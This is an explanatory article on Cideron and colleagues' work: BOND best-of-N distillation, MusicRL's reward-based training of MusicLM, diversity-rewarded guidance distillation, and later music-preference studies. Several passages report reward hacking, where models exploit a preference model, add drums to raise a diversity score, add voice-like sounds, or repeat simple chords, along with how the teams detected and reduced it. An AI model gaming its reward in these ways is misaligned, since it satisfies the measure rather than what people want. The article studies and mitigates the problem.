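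Training with a large $N$ would take a lot of computation, so the practical version works in small steps. Choosing the better of two answers, each already the better of two, gives the best of four, and ten such rounds give the best of 1,024. For each prompt, a reference model called the anchor writes two answers and the policy writes one. The policy learns to imitate the better of the anchor's answers, and receives a penalty if its own is worse than both. The anchor's weights then move a small part of the way towards the policy's, so the answers the policy learns from keep improving.

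These small moves make the anchor a running average of past policies. Ramé and other colleagues had seen similar benefits in WARP, a method for averaging policies. Cideron did not co-author WARP or *Rewarded Soups*, Ramé's earlier work on merging policies trained for different rewards.

The team compared BOND with a standard RL algorithm at four strengths of KL penalty, using a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters. For a given distance from the original model, BOND achieved a higher reward than the standard algorithm did at any of the four strengths. BOND also didn't require choosing a penalty strength in advance, but developers still have to decide when to stop training because the reward and the distance both keep growing. The reward model scored the answers, so the comparison shows that BOND increases the reward efficiently, but it doesn't show whether people liked the answers more.

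According to Sessa and colleagues, Google DeepMind also used BOND to fine-tune models that it released, including Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 did better than a similar model from the French company Mistral on safety and following instructions. The two models also differed in their data and earlier training, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from BOND.

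## How did Cideron apply human feedback to music generation?

Both music papers on which Cideron is lead author build on MusicLM, a Google model that turns a written description into a recording. MusicRL (February 2024) trained MusicLM with RL on three rewards, one learned from the choices of MusicLM users. Its contributions statement lists Cideron and Andrea Agostinelli, first author of the original MusicLM paper, as the project's main investigators. Other team members built particular parts, including Neil Zeghidour, Mauro Verzetti and Victor Ungureanu, who worked on the reward for sound quality.

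### MusicRL's three rewards

One reward measures how well the music matches the prompt. A network called MuLan converts both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. MuLan works on 10-second clips and the music lasts 30 seconds, so the team averaged the scores of three segments.

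Another reward measures acoustic quality, or whether a clip sounds like a professional recording or has audible flaws. A network predicts the average score, from 1 to 5, that people would give the clip. Three raters scored each of the network's training clips and were told to ignore how good the music was.

The last reward is a model of user preference. To collect the data, the team put MusicLM on AI Test Kitchen, a Google website where the public could try experimental models. Each prompt produced two 20-second clips, and the user could award a trophy to one of them. The site didn't say what the trophy was for, because Cideron and colleagues wanted to capture people's overall taste. They kept only the choices of users who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000. They trained the reward model on 285,000 of these and tested it on the other 15,000. The model started as a copy of MusicLM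 because early versions trained from scratch predicted preferences no better than chance.

### Why the team applied the rewards in sequence

The team trained three main variants:

| Model | Starting point | Reward | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R | MusicLM | Text match and acoustic quality | 10,000 |
| MusicRL-U | MusicLM | User preference | 2,000 |
| MusicRL-RU | MusicRL-R | User preference | 1,000 |

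MusicRL-R was trained on rewards for both text match and quality, and it came close to the best result on each. Training on quality alone raised the predicted quality score from 3.5 to 4.6, but text match only from 0.58 to 0.61. Training on text match alone raised text match to 0.71 and quality to 4.1. With both rewards, MusicRL-R reached 0.71 on text match and 4.4 on quality.

Training on user preference after the other two rewards worked better than training on all three together. Cideron and colleagues suggest this is because the rewards need different amounts of training. The policy started to exploit errors in the user-preference model in under 2,000 steps, while the other two rewards took about 10,000 steps to optimise, so a joint run would be too long for one reward or too short for the others. In the second stage, the KL penalty kept the policy close to MusicRL-R instead of the original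 MusicLM, so the penalty didn't work against the gains from the first stage.

Both kinds of training lowered scores on other measures when the team continued them for too long. After 10,000 steps of training on quality alone, the music began to score lower with the user-preference model. Too much training on user preference sharply reduced how well the music matched the text. This is reward hacking, and it happened despite the KL penalty. The team could detect it by scoring the music with the rewards they weren't training on. They chose which version of each model to keep by looking at all the scores and listening to the music.

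### How listeners rated the results

The team tested the models on 101 prompts, ranging from "a gregorian chant" to "grunge with a drum n bass beat". The raters had more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles. They heard clips from two models for the same prompt and scored each clip from 1 to 5, considering how well it matched the prompt, its sound quality and its overall appeal. Three raters judged each pair of clips, which gave 303 judgments for each pair of models.

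MusicRL-R had a win rate of 83% against MusicLM, MusicRL-U 74%, and MusicRL-RU 87%, excluding ties. MusicRL-R won 65% of its comparisons, tied 22.1% and lost 12.9%, so counting each tie as half a win would lower its rate to 76%. MusicRL-RU also beat MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U, with win rates of 66% and 62%, so user preference added something that the other two rewards did not capture.

Cideron and colleagues point out that the feedback came from the website's users, but the judgments came from selected raters. The results therefore don't directly show whether users would have preferred the new models. The users had also heard clips from a different version of MusicLM than the one the team trained.

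### What the preferences revealed

The reward model correctly predicted 60% of the 15,000 choices kept for testing, when guessing would get 50%. Members of the team who judged 156 of the pairs themselves also agreed with the user 60% of the time. For a well-known set of comparisons between text summaries, the corresponding figure is 73 to 77%.

The team also examined what drove users' choices. Users preferred the clip with the better text match only 51.6% of the time, and the one with the higher quality score 53.3% of the time. A reward model that never saw the prompt was about as accurate as one that did. But when the team cut the clips to between three and five seconds, accuracy fell from 60% to 56%. A few seconds should be enough to judge sound quality, so users were probably also responding to something that takes longer to hear, such as how a melody develops.

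Users may still have cared how well the music matched their prompts. Both clips came from the same model and the same prompt, so they may often have matched it about equally well. MuLan is also an imperfect measure of the match.

### Guidance improves quality but reduces variety

The other music paper, *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation*, first appeared in October 2024 and later at the ICLR conference. In it, Cideron, Agostinelli and colleagues (2025) started from MusicRL-R and tried to make its music both better and more varied. Cideron is the first and corresponding author.

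CFG stands for classifier-free guidance, a common way to make image and audio generators follow a prompt more closely. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a raw score, or logit. With guidance, it calculates the logits twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty or undesirable prompt. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$z = \gamma \, z_{\text{prompt}} + (1-\gamma) \, z_{\text{other}}$$

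Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the guidance, and $\gamma = 1$ means no guidance. Suppose a token has a logit of 2 with the prompt and 1 without it. At $\gamma = 3$, its new logit is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. A token with a logit of 2 in both cases stays at 2. The two tokens were equally likely before guidance, but the first is now about seven times as likely as the second because the prompt raised its logit. The team used "Bad audio quality." as the second prompt, so guidance also steered the music away from poor recordings.

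Guidance doubles the computation, since the model must calculate two sets of logits for each token. It also makes the outputs more alike by concentrating on what is most typical of the prompt. When the team used the prompt "Rock song." several times, the guitars tended to sound very similar. The team's diversity score fell from about 0.5 without guidance to 0.3 at strength 7.

### Training the effect into the model

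To avoid the extra computation, the team used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The teacher is usually a larger model, but here both are MusicRL-R, and only the teacher uses guidance. The student generates a piece, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own pieces, it learns how to continue the sequences it actually produces. After training, it needs only one set of logits per token.

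A student that copies the teacher also copies its lack of variety, so the team added a reward for diversity. The student generates two pieces, $y_1$ and $y_2$, for the same prompt, and a network $E$ turns each into an embedding. The reward is

$$r_D(y_1, y_2) = 1 - \cos\big(E(y_1), E(y_2)\big)$$

Two identical pieces get 0, and two pieces whose embeddings are at right angles get 1. The team had trained $E$ to put excerpts from the same recording close together and excerpts from different recordings far apart. RL then makes the student more likely to produce pieces that differ from each other. The full objective is to maximise

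$$Q(\theta) + \beta \, D(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, $Q$ is minus the KL divergence between the student and the guided teacher, $D$ is the average diversity reward, and $\beta$ sets how much diversity counts. QD-RL spread its variety across a population of agents, while this method trains a single model to give different answers.

Developers have to choose $\beta$ before training. To allow a choice afterwards, the team trained a quality-focused model with $\beta = 0$ and a diversity-focused one with $\beta = 15$, then merged their parameters:

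$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda) \, \theta_{\text{quality}} + \lambda \, \theta_{\text{diversity}}$$

WARM averaged reward models that shared one goal, whereas this method averages two music models with different goals. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 gradually shifts the merged model from quality to diversity without further training. On the automatic measures, diversity changed roughly in proportion to $\lambda$, while quality stayed higher than a proportional trade-off would predict. Merged models also did better than models trained with an intermediate $\beta$.

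### What people heard

Raters compared the models for quality on about 100 prompts. For diversity, they used 50 prompts and listened to two clips from each model. Three raters judged each comparison. These are the win rates against MusicRL-R with guidance at strength 3:

| Model | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R without guidance | 32% | 78% |
| Quality-focused model | 50% | 48% |
| Diversity-focused model | 41% | 73% |
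| Equal merger of the two | 51% | 57% |

A tie counts as half a win here, so the figures aren't comparable with those for MusicRL. The quality-focused model matched the guided model on both measures with half the computation, so distillation worked. The merged model was as good as the guided one and somewhat more varied, winning 74 of the diversity comparisons, losing 53 and tying 23. It was still much less varied than MusicRL-R without guidance, which won 72% of the diversity comparisons between the two.

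The diversity reward was also open to hacking. On the automatic measure, the diversity-focused model scored 0.60 and unguided MusicRL-R scored 0.46, but raters found the two equally varied. Cideron and colleagues noticed models trained for diversity sometimes added too many background drums, probably because drums strongly affected the embeddings. A higher $\beta$ also lowered the text-match score, so some of the variety came from straying from the prompt. Cideron and colleagues suggest learning the embeddings from people's judgments of similarity, or using separate rewards for variety in features such as voice, key and tempo.

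### Later work on music preferences

Google kept MusicRL's 300,000 choices private. Herremans and Roy criticise this in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) because it makes the work hard to reproduce. They add that hardly anyone has tried to fit music models to individual tastes, and that current systems mostly reflect Western music.

Public collections of human ratings have since become available. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) lists several, including Music Arena, a live site where people compare music generators, and adds one that covers lyrics and audio prompts. Some newer studies also separate questions that MusicRL's single trophy combined. For *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), researchers prepared 7,800 questions about which clip people preferred and another 7,800 about which clip better fitted a description.

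In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a public reward model on about 17,500 comparisons from four open collections. It predicted 71% of held-out choices, against 60% for MusicRL's reward model, but its task was probably easier because many of its pairs came from different music generators, while MusicRL's came from one. The model was 91% accurate on a set of songs that the researchers had paired because their ratings clearly differed, and 67% accurate on the largest set.

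Their results support two of MusicRL's findings. Giving the reward model the prompt made no significant difference to its accuracy, although some of the raters had never seen the prompts. Two of the researchers judged 30 pairs from Music Arena, and one agreed with the public's votes on only 63% of them and the other on 70%. They agreed with each other on 87%, which suggests that some of the disagreement in such data reflects differences between groups of listeners rather than random choices.

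Other teams have tried to avoid collecting so many preferences. In *DRAGON*, Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) rewarded a music generator for resembling a set of good examples. Listeners preferred the quality of its music 61% of the time, although it was trained without human ratings. In the DRAGON team's own ratings data, an automatic text-match score correlated at only 0.19 with how much people liked the music. This fits MusicRL's finding that text match is a poor predictor of preference.

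Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-FlowDPO*, object that MusicRL needs a lot of human annotation. They used three automatic scores, for text match, production quality and musical consistency, to choose pairs of clips in which one was better on all three. They then trained the generator directly on these pairs, without RL. Listeners preferred the trained model to the original, with wins exceeding losses by 17 percentage points, but text match did not clearly improve. Training on text match alone made the rhythm less steady, while using all three scores made it steadier. This supports MusicRL's use of combined rewards, but suggests that some of them can require less human annotation than user feedback does.

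Reward hacking has remained a problem. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used TuneJury to train a small generator of instrumental music. TuneJury's scores partly depended on whether a recording had vocals, and the generator learned to add voice-like sounds. Removing the vocals from the training music before scoring it improved the results, but the team still had to filter voice-like sounds out of the finished pieces.

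*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in a model that plays chords along with a live melody. RL rewarded chords that fitted the melody, and the model learned to repeat a few simple ones. A KL penalty didn't prevent this. The team trained a second network to tell the model's chords from those in real music, and rewarded the model for chords that this network classified as real. This reward favours outputs that resemble human music, which is itself varied, whereas Cideron's diversity reward favours outputs that differ from each other. In simulations and a study with 12 expert musicians, the new reward made the chords more varied and made them fit the melody better.
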